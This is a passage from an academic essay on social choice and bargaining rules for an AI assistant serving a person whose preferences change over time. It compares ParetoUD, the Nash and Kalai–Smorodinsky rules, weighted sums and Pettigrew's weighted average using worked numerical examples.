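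This holds in Bob's case. If the system shows him conspiracy theories on $N$ of three steps, ordinary Bob's regret is $110N$ and believing Bob's is $200(3 - N)$. The larger regret is 600 with no exposures, 400 with one, 220 with two and 330 with three. A system that minimizes the larger regret and has to fix the number of exposures in advance would therefore show Bob conspiracy theories on two steps. The same rule would select inaction if believing Bob's rewards were a twentieth as large, and exposure on every step if they were ten times as large.

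The rule is less dangerous when it only chooses among policies that are already efficient and unambiguously desirable, but its choice still depends on how each self's utility is scaled. In the example with policies A, B and C, the largest regrets are 3, 4 and 7, so the rule selects A. Multiplying self 2's gains by ten changes the largest regrets to 30, 10 and 7, so the rule selects C.

The authors base their doubts about the standard social choice rules on their preliminary trials. They report the outcome in one sentence, without numbers, and don't say which rules they tried, on which examples, or how they put the selves' rewards on a common scale.

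Bob's case shows how such an impression could arise. Over three steps with $N$ exposures to conspiracy theories, ordinary Bob's total is $30 - 110N$ and believing Bob's is $-300 + 200N$. The sum is $-270 + 90N$, so a utilitarian system would show him conspiracy theories every time. The lower of the two totals is −300 with no exposures, −100 with one, −190 with two and −300 with three, so a Rawlsian system that fixed the number in advance would choose one exposure. Both results depend on comparing the two Bobs' numbers as they stand, and on using the rule as the whole objective without first requiring unambiguous desirability.

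A related risk appears in 2013 work on collective decisions over time by the computer scientists David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia. As Carroll and colleagues understand it, the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if these bring people's later preferences into agreement. Pareto efficiency alone wouldn't always exclude such a policy, because later selves may welcome the result. Unambiguous desirability would exclude it whenever the earlier selves preferred inaction to the whole course of events.

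Adding up different selves' rewards also gives each self a motive to exaggerate. Ordinary Bob could prevent his conversion by reporting a much larger loss. The believing Bob could respond by reporting a much larger gain, and neither would have a reason to stop. Under ParetoUD, exaggerating a gain or a loss achieves nothing, but a self could still benefit by lying about which policies it prefers to inaction. For instance, Self 2 could secure C, its favourite, by claiming that A and B are worse for it than inaction.

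### The charge of excessive caution

Carroll and colleagues say the main drawback of their proposal is its caution, because they expect inaction to be the only unambiguously desirable policy in many domains. They reply that where no action is unambiguously good, it may be worth asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

That is a good answer for a system whose main effect would be to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It is less convincing for Diana's trainer, which she might have bought while energised to use on days when she is tired. Leaving her on the couch favours her tired self over her energised one. The paper doesn't claim to avoid this problem. It concludes that designers face a trade-off between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which risks privileging inaction, and making contested judgements about which influence is acceptable.

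Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, and that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health programmes treat the desire to smoke as a product of addiction and misinformation, and as something they may legitimately try to change. Under ParetoUD, an assistant that helped someone quit smoking would need the approval of the self who craves the next cigarette.

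Kanwal and Tran propose that designers govern how preferences develop, so that people can endorse the changes on reflection and are protected from manipulation. This would allow more help than ParetoUD does, but someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation and whose reflection matters. ParetoUD was an attempt to avoid such decisions.

Cautious systems might also trap people in outdated values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which each person's assistant keeps a running estimate of their values and pulls the person back towards that estimate. When social conditions changed, a pull of fixed strength could stop people from adapting in time. This doesn't count directly against ParetoUD, because the assistants in the model cause the harm by acting, and a person whose assistant does nothing can still change.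 But ParetoUD might prevent an assistant from helping someone adapt faster if the self with the outdated values objected.

The requirement of unambiguous desirability causes the excessive caution, and adding a social choice rule afterwards wouldn't fix it. For Bob and Diana, such a rule would have only inaction to choose from. The rule makes a difference only when several policies are both Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable, as in Taylor's case or in the choice among A, B and C. In those cases the assistant can already act, but ParetoUD gives it no reason to prefer gains of 8 and 4 to gains of 12 and 2.

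## Dividing the gains by a bargaining rule

A bargaining rule can supply such a reason without putting the selves' utilities on a common scale. Two people making a deal each need to know only what they would get from every possible deal and from no deal. They don't have to work out first whose satisfaction counts for more. If we treat the selves as bargainers, the policies are the possible deals, and inaction is the result if they fail to agree. Bargaining theorists call the payoffs without agreement the *disagreement point*.

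Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives an example in which Bill and Jack swap possessions. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. Each man's utility scale is arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill got the better deal. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would lead to the same swap.

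Selves can't bargain with each other, since ordinary Bob and believing Bob never meet. This weakens the support that Nash's rule gets from models of negotiation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a model in which two people take turns proposing how to split a pie that loses value with every refusal. If each refusal halves the pie's value, the first proposer gets two thirds. If each refusal removes only 1%, the first proposer gets 50.25%, and as the loss shrinks further, the split approaches the one that Nash's rule selects. For selves, the rule has to be justified instead as the choice of a fair arbitrator, and that justification depends on the rule's axioms.

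### The Nash rule and its axioms

Among the policies and lotteries that leave no self worse off than inaction, the Nash rule selects the one with the largest product of gains:

$$\max_\pi \prod_{\theta \in \Theta} G_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_\theta(\pi) \geq 0 \text{ for every } \theta.$$

In the running example, as the earlier table showed, it selects B. Lotteries don't change this. If the assistant chooses A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the product is

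$$(8 + 4p)(4 - 2p) = 32 - 8p^2,$$

which is largest when $p$ is zero. Mixing C into B with probability $q$ gives $32 - 4q - 3q^2$, which is also largest at zero. Every other lottery is dominated by one of these or by B itself.

Nash proved that, when lotteries are available, his is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: no available option dominates the chosen one.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the parties leaves the set of possible gains unchanged, both parties gain the same amount.
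- *Scale invariance*: a positive affine transformation of one party's utilities doesn't change the choice.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that the rule didn't choose doesn't change the choice, provided that the disagreement point stays the same.

The last axiom shares its name with Arrow's condition but is a different requirement. It concerns what happens when some options disappear and all the utilities stay the same. The product rule satisfies this axiom but violates Arrow's condition.

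The first step of the proof is to rescale each self's gains so that the option with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). Because the rule is scale invariant, this cannot affect the choice. In the running example, dividing self 1's gains by 8 and self 2's by 4 turns B into (1, 1), A into (1.5, 0.5) and C into (0.625, 1.25).

After the rescaling, no available pair of gains can add up to more than 2. Suppose that some pair $(x, y)$ did. A lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$ of $(x, y)$, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have the product

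$$\big(1 + \varepsilon(x-1)\big)\big(1 + \varepsilon(y-1)\big) = 1 + \varepsilon(x + y - 2) + \varepsilon^2 (x-1)(y-1).$$

For small enough $\varepsilon$, this product is greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product. So all the available gains lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the example, the rescaled gains add up to 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.875 for C.

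Now imagine that every point of the triangle were available. The triangle is symmetric between the two selves, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must give them equal gains. By efficiency, these gains must lie on the triangle's long side, and the only such point is (1, 1). Finally, take away the points that aren't really available. Since (1, 1) remains, independence requires the rule to go on choosing it. Undoing the rescaling gives gains of 8 and 4, so the rule must select B. (Nash enclosed the set in a square, which also covers outcomes that leave someone worse off than disagreement.)

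The last step is the most disputed. The lecture notes *Bargaining* defend it by arguing that removing an outcome's competitors can only make that outcome easier to justify. Opponents argue that the best a party could have hoped for affects what counts as a fair share, even if nobody chooses that option.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for two parties based on that opposing view. Let $M_\theta$ be the largest gain that self $\theta$ could get from any policy that leaves no self worse off than inaction. The rule selects the efficient option that gives both selves the same share of their largest gains:

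$$\frac{G_1(\pi)}{M_1} = \frac{G_2(\pi)}{M_2}.$$

This rule needs no common scale either, because multiplying a self's utilities changes the top and bottom of its fraction by the same factor.

In the example the largest gains are 12 and 5. A gives the selves 100% and 40% of these, B gives them 67% and 80%, and C gives them 42% and 100%. None of the three equalises the shares, but a lottery between A and B can. If A has probability $p$, the condition is

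$$\frac{8 + 4p}{12} = \frac{4 - 2p}{5},$$

so $p = 2/11$. The assistant selects A with probability 2/11 and B with probability 9/11. The expected gains are about 8.73 and 3.64, or 73% of each self's maximum. Without lotteries, the closest substitute is to make the smaller share as large as possible, which again selects B.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with *monotonicity*, which requires that a party not end up with less when new options appear and the other party's largest gain stays the same. The Nash rule fails this test. Without B, it would mix A and C, choosing A with probability 10/21, and the gains would be about 8.33 for self 1 and 3.57 for self 2. Adding B gives the assistant a better option and leaves each self's largest gain unchanged, but self 1's gain falls to 8. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, adding B raises self 1's gain from 8.45 to 8.73 and self 2's from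 3.52 to 3.64.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the assistant could no longer choose A with a probability above 2/11. The lottery the rule selected would still be available, but self 1's largest possible gain would drop from 12 to 8.73. The rule would now mix B with C, giving self 1 a gain of about 7.36 and self 2 a gain of about 4.21. Self 1 would be worse off because the assistant had lost options it was never going to use.

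With more than two selves, the rule can fail. Suppose that stuck Taylor gains 1 from either career, while the cook and teacher selves each gain 1 from their own career and 0.5 from the other. Stuck Taylor gets its largest gain whenever the assistant acts, but no lottery gives both of the other selves theirs. Only inaction gives each self the same share of its largest gain, and that share is zero. The rule must therefore give up exact equality, for instance by making the smallest share as large as possible. This selects a coin toss between the careers, which gives stuck Taylor 100% of its largest gain and each of the others 75%. The Nash rule also selects the coin toss, without needing any change. The product of the gains is 0.5625 for the coin toss and 0.5 for either career alone.

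Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, compares the two bargaining rules as ways for agents in distant parts of the universe to settle on a compromise without communicating. He prefers a bargaining rule to a sum of rescaled utilities, because such a sum can leave a party worse off than it would be without a compromise. Unambiguous desirability already rules this out for the selves. Of the two bargaining rules, he prefers Nash's, partly because it satisfies an axiom from the economist Terje Lensberg that can replace independence when there are many parties. The axiom requires that nobody's gain change if we hold some parties' gains fixed and apply the rule again to the rest.

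Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule handles parties with the same goals. In his example, two parties share one goal, a third has another, and they must divide a surplus of 1 between the two goals. The rule gives each goal half, as if the first two parties were one. The Nash rule would give the shared goal two thirds.

For selves, though, the Nash rule's behaviour may be more worrying, because a model of a person could contain many nearly identical selves, depending on how finely the designer divides states of mind. If we count self 2 three times, the products become 96 for A, 512 for B and 625 for C, so the Nash rule switches to C even though the person's preferences have not changed.

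### What the rules still need

Symmetry therefore involves an implicit decision about what it means to treat the parties equally. Nash presented the axiom as an assumption of equal bargaining skill. Without it, the other axioms also allow a weighted version of the rule, which raises each self's gain to a power, its weight, before multiplying. Equal weights are a natural convention, but they don't follow from the selves' utilities. If self 1 has weight $w$ and self 2 has weight $1 - w$, and the assistant can't use lotteries, the weighted rule selects A when $w$ is above about 0.63, C when it is below about 0.32, and B in between.

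The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules also depend on a disagreement point, here the selves' payoffs from inaction. In the earlier example, raising self 1's inaction payoff from 20 to 25 is enough to give A a larger product than B. A bargainer with less to lose from a breakdown can hold out for more, and both rules give selves the same advantage. A rule can be independent of scale without using a disagreement point. For example, Gonczarowski and Segev measure each party's losses against the range of its utilities over the efficient options.

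Finally, the utilities must correctly represent each self's attitude to risk. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two parties choose a number $x$ between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and has utility $-x^2$, the second wants 1 and has utility $-(x-1)^2$, and each gets $-1$ if they fail to agree. Both rules select 1/2. If we replace the first party's utility with $-x^4$, that party still ranks the numbers in the same order, but the Nash rule now selects about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule about 0.62.

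If the new cost function reflects how the first party feels about lotteries, there are grounds for the change. But it could also be a measurement error. Gupta and colleagues point out that such distortions can arise when a system infers numerical utilities from people's choices between pairs of options, which is a common way to train AI models. They prove that no method can always find either rule's answer using only the direction in which each party would most like to move from any given point. In the example, the first party always wants to move towards 0 and the second towards 1, whichever cost function the first party has.

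Their alternative uses only these directions. A mediator starts from an option and repeatedly takes a small step. Each step gives more weight to parties whose favourite options are further from the current one. In the example, this leads to 1/2 for both cost functions. In a simulation with ten agents choosing positions on a plane, the researchers distorted the costs of half the agents while preserving their rankings. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes shifted sharply in favour of those agents, but the new method's outcome stayed balanced.

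The method replaces a scale of utility with distances between options, which can be just as arbitrary. If we described each option in the example by $z = x^2$ instead of $x$, the method would settle on $z = 1/2$, which is $x \approx 0.71$. The method suits problems such as dividing an investment fund, where money provides a natural measure of distance, but policies like A, B and C have no obvious distances between them.

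### When one self has nothing to gain

Nash considered only cases in which both parties could gain. Suppose the person has a third self, which is indifferent between inaction and all three policies. Every product of gains is then zero, so the Nash rule ranks B equal to doing nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would require dividing by zero. The usual remedy is to leave such a self out of the calculation while still requiring that the chosen policy not make it worse off.

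The product of the selves' gains can also be zero under every policy when each self could gain from some policy but no single policy helps them all. For instance, one policy might help only self 1 and another only self 2. A lottery between the two gives both selves a positive expected gain. Nash noted that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who benefits.

Leaving out the indifferent self creates an awkward jump in the rule's choice. Suppose the third self gains 0.001 from A and still gains nothing from B or C. It now belongs in the calculation, so A is the only one of the three policies with a positive product. The Nash rule selects A even when lotteries are available. Self 2's gain falls from 4 to 2 because of the third self's negligible interest in A.

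### Stakes and risk aversion

A general objection to rules without a common scale is that they don't account for how much is at stake. Suppose self 1 would gain better film recommendations and self 2 would gain relief from severe pain. If each self's gains from A, B and C were in the same proportions as in the example above, both rules would give the same results as before. Most people would want the relief from pain to count for more.

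A defender of these rules can reply that judging one self's stakes to be larger is itself a comparison between selves. If such comparisons are meaningful, the designer has a reason to use a rule that includes them. If they aren't, there is no fact about whose stakes are larger for the rule to overlook. Ignoring scale also prevents a self from gaining by multiplying all its reported rewards by a thousand. This reply is enough to defend the rules to someone who doubts that selves can be compared, but it doesn't give someone who thinks the pain plainly matters more a reason to use them.

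Both rules also tend to give less to parties who dislike risk. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. The first person's utility equals their share. The second person is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of their share. The Nash rule gives the second person a third of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 38%. If neither were risk-averse, both rules would give each person half. Garrido-Merchán attributes the Nash result to scale invariance, which he thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks, but both rules are scale-invariant.

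However, the size of the slices may be the wrong way to compare how well the two people do. Under Nash's rule, the cautious person gets a third of the pie, which they value as much as a 58% chance of the whole pie. The other person gets two thirds, which they value as much as a 67% chance. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each person values their slice as much as a 62% chance. Judged by their own choices between lotteries, then, the two do equally well under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and similarly well under Nash's.

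This answer relies on a person's willingness to gamble, which may be a poor measure of how much they benefit from what they get. If two selves benefit equally from an hour of the assistant's help, it seems unfair to give one less help because it is more afraid of losing.

### Bargaining between moral theories

The closest developed application of this approach is to moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is true and the theories may recommend different actions. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the theories as bargainers within one agent. It uses the weighted Nash rule, weighting each theory by the agent's *credence* in it, or degree of confidence that it is true. Two copies of the same theory have the same influence as one theory with their combined credence, so this version avoids counting a party twice,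 but selves have no obvious equivalent of credences to use as weights.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They list several possible disagreement points, including doing nothing, but don't choose among them.

The main alternative to bargaining is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. Each theory assigns every action a number for how strongly moral reasons favour it, and the agent picks the action with the highest average, weighted by credence. This requires the theories' numbers to be on a common scale, which bargaining doesn't need. It can also lead to fanaticism. Someone who is almost certain that insects can't suffer might still feel obliged to devote their life to helping them, because there are about $10^{19}$ insects alive at any time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt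 find that the Nash rule is less prone to such conclusions but doesn't rule them out, because an unfavourable disagreement point can leave even a theory with high credence in a weak bargaining position.

They are less impressed by how the rule compromises. Maximising the weighted product is the same as maximising

$$\sum_i p_i \log\big(u_i(a) - d_i\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $u_i(a)$ is the expected value of action $a$ according to that theory, and $d_i$ is its disagreement payoff. Because the logarithm rises ever more slowly, the rule favours actions that every theory rates fairly well. But it considers only each theory's expected value. In one of their examples, James can divide a charitable budget between fighting poverty and helping animals. If each theory's valuation rises in proportion to the money spent, the rule is indifferent between splitting the budget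 and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. The rule would be equally indifferent between a steady compromise among selves and a gamble that gives one self everything.

The 2019 draft tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version called bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

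Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a version in which each theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. If there is no agreement, each theory spends its own share. In one example, Jane is torn equally between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. With fractions $f$, $c$ and $m$ of her money going to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets, the theories value the outcome at

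$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad \text{and} \quad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

If half the money goes to each theory's top-ranked cause, the effects cancel and the result is worth 0 under both theories. The Nash rule allocates all the money to malaria nets, which is worth 3 under both.

If a theory has nothing to gain from a deal, Kaczmarek and colleagues let the agent either make the deal or leave it. When the agent can't divide a choice, they give each theory a chance of deciding in a lottery, equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and let the theories make deals before the draw. If no deal settles the choice, the agent could follow the draw or take the option most likely to win it. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether following the draw is acceptable.

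Part of the motivation for the property rights approach is that resources should be shared in proportion to credence, which the earlier bargaining model doesn't always do. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes an agent with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. The health theory is averse to risk, and its value is the square root of the fraction of the money that goes to health. The other theory's value is proportional to the money it receives. If the fallback is a lottery in which each theory's chance of taking control equals the agent's credence in it, the weighted Nash rule gives health only about 50% of the money, a sixth less than its proportional share of 60%, because the health theory is averse to risk.

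### One large bargain or many small ones

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the result depends on how we divide up the decisions. In their example, Jenny faces two separate choices. One is between killing one person and letting two die, and the other is between donating to reduce the risk of human extinction and donating to help homeless people. She is torn equally between a utilitarian theory, which cares mostly about the donation, and common-sense morality, which cares mostly about not killing. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the utilitarian theory's value first and common-sense morality's second.

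| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Donate to help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, with the worst outcome for each theory as the disagreement point, each bargain involves just two options, and the theories disagree about which is better. Under the Nash rule, Jenny then tosses a fair coin for each choice. This plan has an expected value of 0 on both theories, and there is a one in four chance that she will kill someone and help the homeless, an outcome with a value of −9 on both.

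If the theories bargain over both choices together, each can concede the issue that matters less to it. If the disagreement point is −10 for each, the worst that either could get from an efficient combination, then letting two die and donating to reduce extinction risk gives each theory a gain of 19, and the Nash rule selects it. So the rule responds to stakes in the sense that it takes account of how much an issue matters to a party compared with other issues, but only if the parties bargain over those issues together.

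A single bargain over everything the agent will ever do would be ideal but impractical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard any narrower scope as arbitrary. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem when the issues are separable according to every theory, because making the best choice on each issue then produces the best overall plan.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover the plans the agent can decide on now, and that this boundary is principled. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should let two die and donate to reduce extinction risk. She can't now decide on a plan for the rest of her life, so the bargain needn't cover one.

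In Carroll and colleagues' model, a policy specifies what the assistant does in every situation. Applying a bargaining rule to whole policies therefore produces one large bargain, in which each self can give way where it cares less in return for getting its way where it cares more. A real designer may have to break the problem up, for instance by training one system to help with exercise and another to help with money. If the selves bargain separately over each system, they may miss exchanges that would have benefited them all. On Kaczmarek and colleagues' test, the size of the bargain would depend on how much the designer can plan at once, so a more capable system could divide the gains differently even if the person's selves and their preferences were the same.

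## Putting the selves on a common scale: sums, equal gains and normalisation

The bargaining rules can select the same policy whether self 2 would gain relief from severe pain or better film recommendations. Anyone who thinks the choice should differ has to compare the sizes of the two selves' gains, and if they state that comparison openly, others can dispute it.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that people need such comparisons whenever they make trade-offs. A health service with limited money, for example, has to judge how much worse a year of kidney failure is than a year of well-managed diabetes. Pettigrew thinks that someone choosing for their past and future selves needs to make the same kind of judgement.

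### Sums, smallest gains and fixed proportions

Suppose for now that a unit of reward means the same for every self. The *weighted sum* gives each self a positive weight $w_\theta$ and selects the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{\theta \in \Theta} w_\theta\, G_\theta(\pi).$$

With equal weights, the rule selects A, whose gains add up to 14. If self 1 has weight $w$ and self 2 has weight $1 - w$, the rule selects A when $w$ is above 1/3, B when it is between 1/4 and 1/3, and C when it is below 1/4. Doubling a self's weight has the same effect as doubling all its rewards, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until we fix the units.

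A second rule maximises the smallest gain, $\min_\theta G_\theta(\pi)$, and selects C. In 1977, Ehud Kalai proposed a related family of *proportional rules*, which fix a ratio between the selves' gains in advance and select the largest gains in that ratio. A ratio of 1:1 selects C, 2:1 selects B, and 3:1 selects a lottery between A (with probability 0.4) and B (0.6), with expected gains of 9.6 and 3.2. The 1:1 rule needs a common unit because it equalises the gains themselves, rather than each self's share of its own largest gain, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does.

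Under a proportional rule, no self loses when new policies become available. If the selves agree on a policy and then bargain again over a larger set, with the first agreement as the fallback, they move further along the same line. They end up where they would have by bargaining once over all the policies. Kalai showed that, given some mild further conditions, only proportional rules guarantee that no self loses from new options.

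The guarantee assumes that the assistant can discard gains. Without C, the largest equal gains would be 4 each, which the assistant would reach by using B and discarding half of self 1's gain. Adding C raises both gains to 5. But an assistant restricted to efficient policies can't discard anything. If it maximises the smallest gain, it chooses B without C and switches to C when C is added, so self 1's gain falls from 8 to 5.

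An advantage of the sum is that small interests have small effects. When a third self gained 0.001 from A and nothing from B or C, the Nash rule had to select A. Maximising the smallest gain also selects A, because A is the only one of the three policies that benefits everyone. In a sum, the third self's gain adds only 0.001 to A's score.

One objection to maximising the sum is that only the total gain counts, regardless of who gets it. John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism, which in his view treats a whole society like one person who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. The objection is weaker when the parties really are selves of one person, but it still has some force because the self that gives something up may not be the one that benefits.

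### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for the weighted sum that doesn't begin by comparing the parties. Applied to selves, it has three premises:

- Each self's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The assistant's own ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If every self is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the assistant.

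Harsanyi proved that the assistant's utility function $U$ must then be a weighted sum of the selves' utility functions $u_\theta$, plus a constant:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} w_\theta\, u_\theta(\pi) + c.$$

If the assistant also prefers whatever is better for some self and no worse for the others, we can take all the weights to be positive.

The running example shows why. Consider a lottery that selects A with probability 10/26 and C with probability 16/26. Self 1 expects a gain of 200/26 and self 2 a gain of 100/26. A second lottery, which selects B with probability 25/26 and inaction otherwise, gives them exactly the same expected gains. Both selves are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the assistant must be too. If we set the value of inaction at zero, this means that

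$$10\,U(A) + 16\,U(C) = 25\,U(B).$$

The assistant's values for A and C determine its value for B. Every weighted sum satisfies this equation, since each side equals 200 times self 1's weight plus 100 times self 2's.

The Nash rule violates the second premise. A coin toss between A and C gives expected gains of 8.5 and 3.5, whose product is 29.75, while the products for A and C are 24 and 25. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which no agent that satisfies the axioms can do.

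Some people think this counts against the premise. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a coin toss can be fairer than giving the benefit to one party outright. In Taylor's case, using the earlier numbers, the three selves' gains add up to 2.5 for either career and for a coin toss between them. An equally weighted sum therefore ranks all three options equally, even though only the coin toss gives the cook self and the teacher self an equal chance of their favourite.

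The argument also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Pettigrew describes Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. If it is a biopic, its value is 3 for Maura and −5 for Noni, and if it is a political drama, the values are reversed. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind they like, so each expects a value of 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. Both want to go, yet the average of their utilities is −1 whichever kind of film it is. This problem can't arise in Carroll and colleagues' model, because the assistant calculates every self's expected total with the same probabilities.

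Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights. If self 1's weight is 1, the best policy is A when self 2's weight is 1, B when it is 2.5 and C when it is 4. An assistant using any of these weights satisfies the premises. Multiplying self 2's utilities by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves $U$ unchanged. The theorem thus shows that a consistent assistant must have some rate of exchange between the selves, but the rate has to come from elsewhere.

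### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew's test for nudges uses a weighted average of the selves' values, and he also proposes such an average as a general rule for decisions. The average can include past selves as well as present and future ones, and the weights add up to one. People use their present beliefs to find the option with the highest expected average.

He treats beliefs and utilities differently because all the selves want accurate beliefs. A self has no complaint if the decision rests on the best current information, but it would have one if only the present self's values counted.

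In his example, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She now values self-direction enough to prefer the conservation job, but police work would lead her to value conformity more.

| Self | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, if she works in conservation | 3 | 5 |

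Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self the weight $\alpha$ and her future self the weight $1 - \alpha$. Joining the police then scores $3\alpha + 10(1 - \alpha)$, and conservation scores 5. She should join the police if $\alpha$ is below 5/7.

This calculation needs more than a common unit, because Pettigrew's rule depends on how well off the selves are in absolute terms as well as on the sizes of their gains. If we subtract 6 from both of the police officer's values, they become 4 and −5, and that self still prefers police work by 9. But joining the police now scores $3\alpha + 4(1 - \alpha)$, which is below 5 for every permitted $\alpha$, so Aneri should choose conservation. The subtraction matters because the police officer's values enter the average only if Aneri becomes a police officer.

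It also depends on the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives little practical guidance because rationality, as Pettigrew understands it, requires only that the weights add up to one. She discusses his case of Fernando, who would like now to commit a tenth of his future pension to charity, but after retiring would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

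Pettigrew thinks it reasonable, though not rationally required, to give more weight to selves that resemble the present one. This favours charity in Fernando's case. Burri replies with the reverse case of Fernanda, who wants portraits now but would prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commission the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to whichever self has the morally better values, and Pettigrew's theory is also compatible with this.

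Weights that favour the present self have another drawback, because the present self keeps changing. Suppose that Fernando values his preferred use of the money at 8 and the other at 2, both now and after his values reverse, and that he always gives three quarters of the weight to the self making the decision. Today, joining the scheme scores 6.5 and staying out scores 3.5. After he retires, leaving the scheme scores 6.5 and remaining in it scores 3.5. If joining and leaving each cost a small fee, he pays twice and ends up with his money uncommitted, which both selves consider worse than never having joined.

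Pettigrew replies that a person can be open to this kind of exploitation without being irrational. Whether or not that reply works for people, an assistant's designer can avoid the problem by setting the weights once and applying them to whole policies, because a plan that is best by a fixed sum remains best by that sum as it unfolds. But the designer then gives up the purpose of favouring the present, which was to have the weights follow whichever self is deciding.

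*The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, an online forum post, raises the same issue for an AI that adds up the preferences of everyone alive at a given moment. One possible solution is to include everyone who has lived, will live or could live, but the post then raises the question of whether the sum should count every possible utility function equally.

### Whoever is present, or a fixed set of selves

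Aneri's average includes different selves depending on what she chooses. One of the strongest examples against sums arises more from this than from adding utilities.

In Carroll and colleagues' example of the added constant, the original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but adding the rewards of whichever self is present favours influence.

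Suppose the assistant adds both selves' scores on every step, whichever self is present. Inaction scores 5 + 25 = 30 and influence scores 0 + 20 = 20, so the best policy is to do nothing throughout. Any positive weights that add up to one give the same result, because each self prefers inaction by 5 and so the weighted average difference is also 5. More generally, if every self in a fixed set prefers one policy to another, every positively weighted sum of their scores is higher for the preferred policy.

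Pettigrew's average fails the test, even though each of his selves judges the whole history. If the assistant influences the person on the first two steps and then stops, the original self is present on the first step and the influenced self on the other two. They value the whole history at 5 and 65. With equal weights on the three steps, the average is

$$\frac{5 + 65 + 65}{3} = 45,$$

compared with 15 for doing nothing. A defender could accept this result on the ground that the influenced self really is better off. But someone who wants to respect preferences that all the selves share has a reason to add over a fixed set.

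The example is therefore an objection only to sums in which the policy determines which selves are included. Carroll and colleagues have another worry, which applies to both kinds of sum. Even if selves are comparable in principle, the designer would need a method of learning rewards accurate enough to get the comparison right. In the running example, the equally weighted sum selects A. If the method had recorded self 2's rewards at less than half their true size, the sum of the true rewards would favour B or C.

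### Axioms for a utilitarian reward function

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, approach the sum through axioms. They model a group whose members' utility functions can change in response to a planner's decisions. At each step the planner chooses an option $x$, and a reward function $R(U, x)$ scores it in light of the members' current utility functions, $U$. They impose four conditions. Two are familiar from Arrow's theorem: the rewards must follow any unanimous preference, and the ranking must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other two are these:

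- *Anonymity*: swapping the members' utility functions among them doesn't change the ranking.
- *Cardinal unit comparability*: the ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by one common positive number and add a separate constant to each member's.

They adapt a 1977 theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers to prove that a reward function satisfies these conditions exactly when it ranks the options at each step by the sum of the members' utilities.

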